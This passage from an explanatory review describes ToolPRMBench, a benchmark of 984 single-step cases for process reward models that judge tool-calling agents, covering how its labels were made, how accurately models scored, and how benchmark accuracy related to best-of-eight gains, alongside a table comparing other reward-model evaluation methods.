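*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests process reward models for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Each of the 984 cases contains the history so far, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one. The format resembles a next-token check, with an action in place of a token.

In one case, the user wants to copy files into another folder. The wrong action passes full file paths to the copy command, but in this environment the command accepts only names in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. A program could check that rule, as it could check the counting rule.

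Most labels in the benchmark rest on weaker evidence. Li and colleagues obtained some wrong actions by following a reference solution and asking a language model for the next step. For others, they let the model attempt the whole task, kept the failures, and had another model find the first mistake and propose a correction. A reference solution may not be the only valid one, so three language models voted on every case, and people reviewed some disputed cases. In a sample of 100 verified cases, human judgment agreed with the labels 96 percent of the time.

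The three commercial language models in the test averaged between 73 and 75 percent accuracy, while process reward models built for mathematics or web browsing scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But on one of the four subsets, the commercial models scored only 41 to 46 percent. In a toy task, accuracy below 50 percent would make a developer check for a reversed sign. Here, the models might share a preference for a certain kind of wrong action, or some of the labels might be wrong, and there is no complete rule to check which explanation is right. A 4-billion-parameter reward model that Li and colleagues trained on part of the data scored 86 percent on the same subset.

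Li and colleagues then used different models to choose the best of eight attempts on two of the underlying benchmarks. Models with higher accuracy on ToolPRMBench tended to produce larger gains on both. Li and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. Selecting with a model that scored below 50 percent often gave worse results than not selecting at all. They did not train a policy on any of these rewards, so their result applies only to search. Studies by Malik and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues found that best-of-N results were easier to predict than the results of policy training.

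### The methods compared

| Method | What decides the right answer | What it covers | Main cost | Measured relation to later results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting table | A rule | All 100 cells, or every context up to five tokens | 100 to 1.1 million scores | None known |
| One-token scan (Christian and colleagues) | Nothing for single tokens, public votes for concepts | Every one-token answer to three prompts | 128,000 or 256,000 scores per prompt and model | Not measured |
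| RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | Programs, people and language models | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four answers | About 7,500 scores per model, after costly labelling | 0.87 for best-of-16; weak for PPO among good models |
| Stand-in true reward (Wen and colleagues) | Another reward model | 2,733 prompts and 90 combinations of models | 35 million scored responses for best-of-1,280, plus PPO runs | 0.75 for best-of-1,280; 0.64 for PPO |
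| *Reward Auditor* | Existing labels, assumed to survive the change | Ten changes to a benchmark | A rewritten data set for each change | −0.88 with the win rate after training on changed data |
| ToolPRMBench (Li and colleagues) | Reference solutions, language models and some human review | 984 single steps | 984 comparisons per model | Positive for best-of-8; PPO not tested |

No published study appears to have measured whether results on a toy check predict results for full-size reward models. The correlations in the table don't test this, because they all compare one evaluation of a full-size model with another. To test it directly, researchers would run a set of training recipes, some with deliberate faults, both on a toy task and at full size. They would then compare the toy scores with the quality of the policies trained with the full-size reward models.
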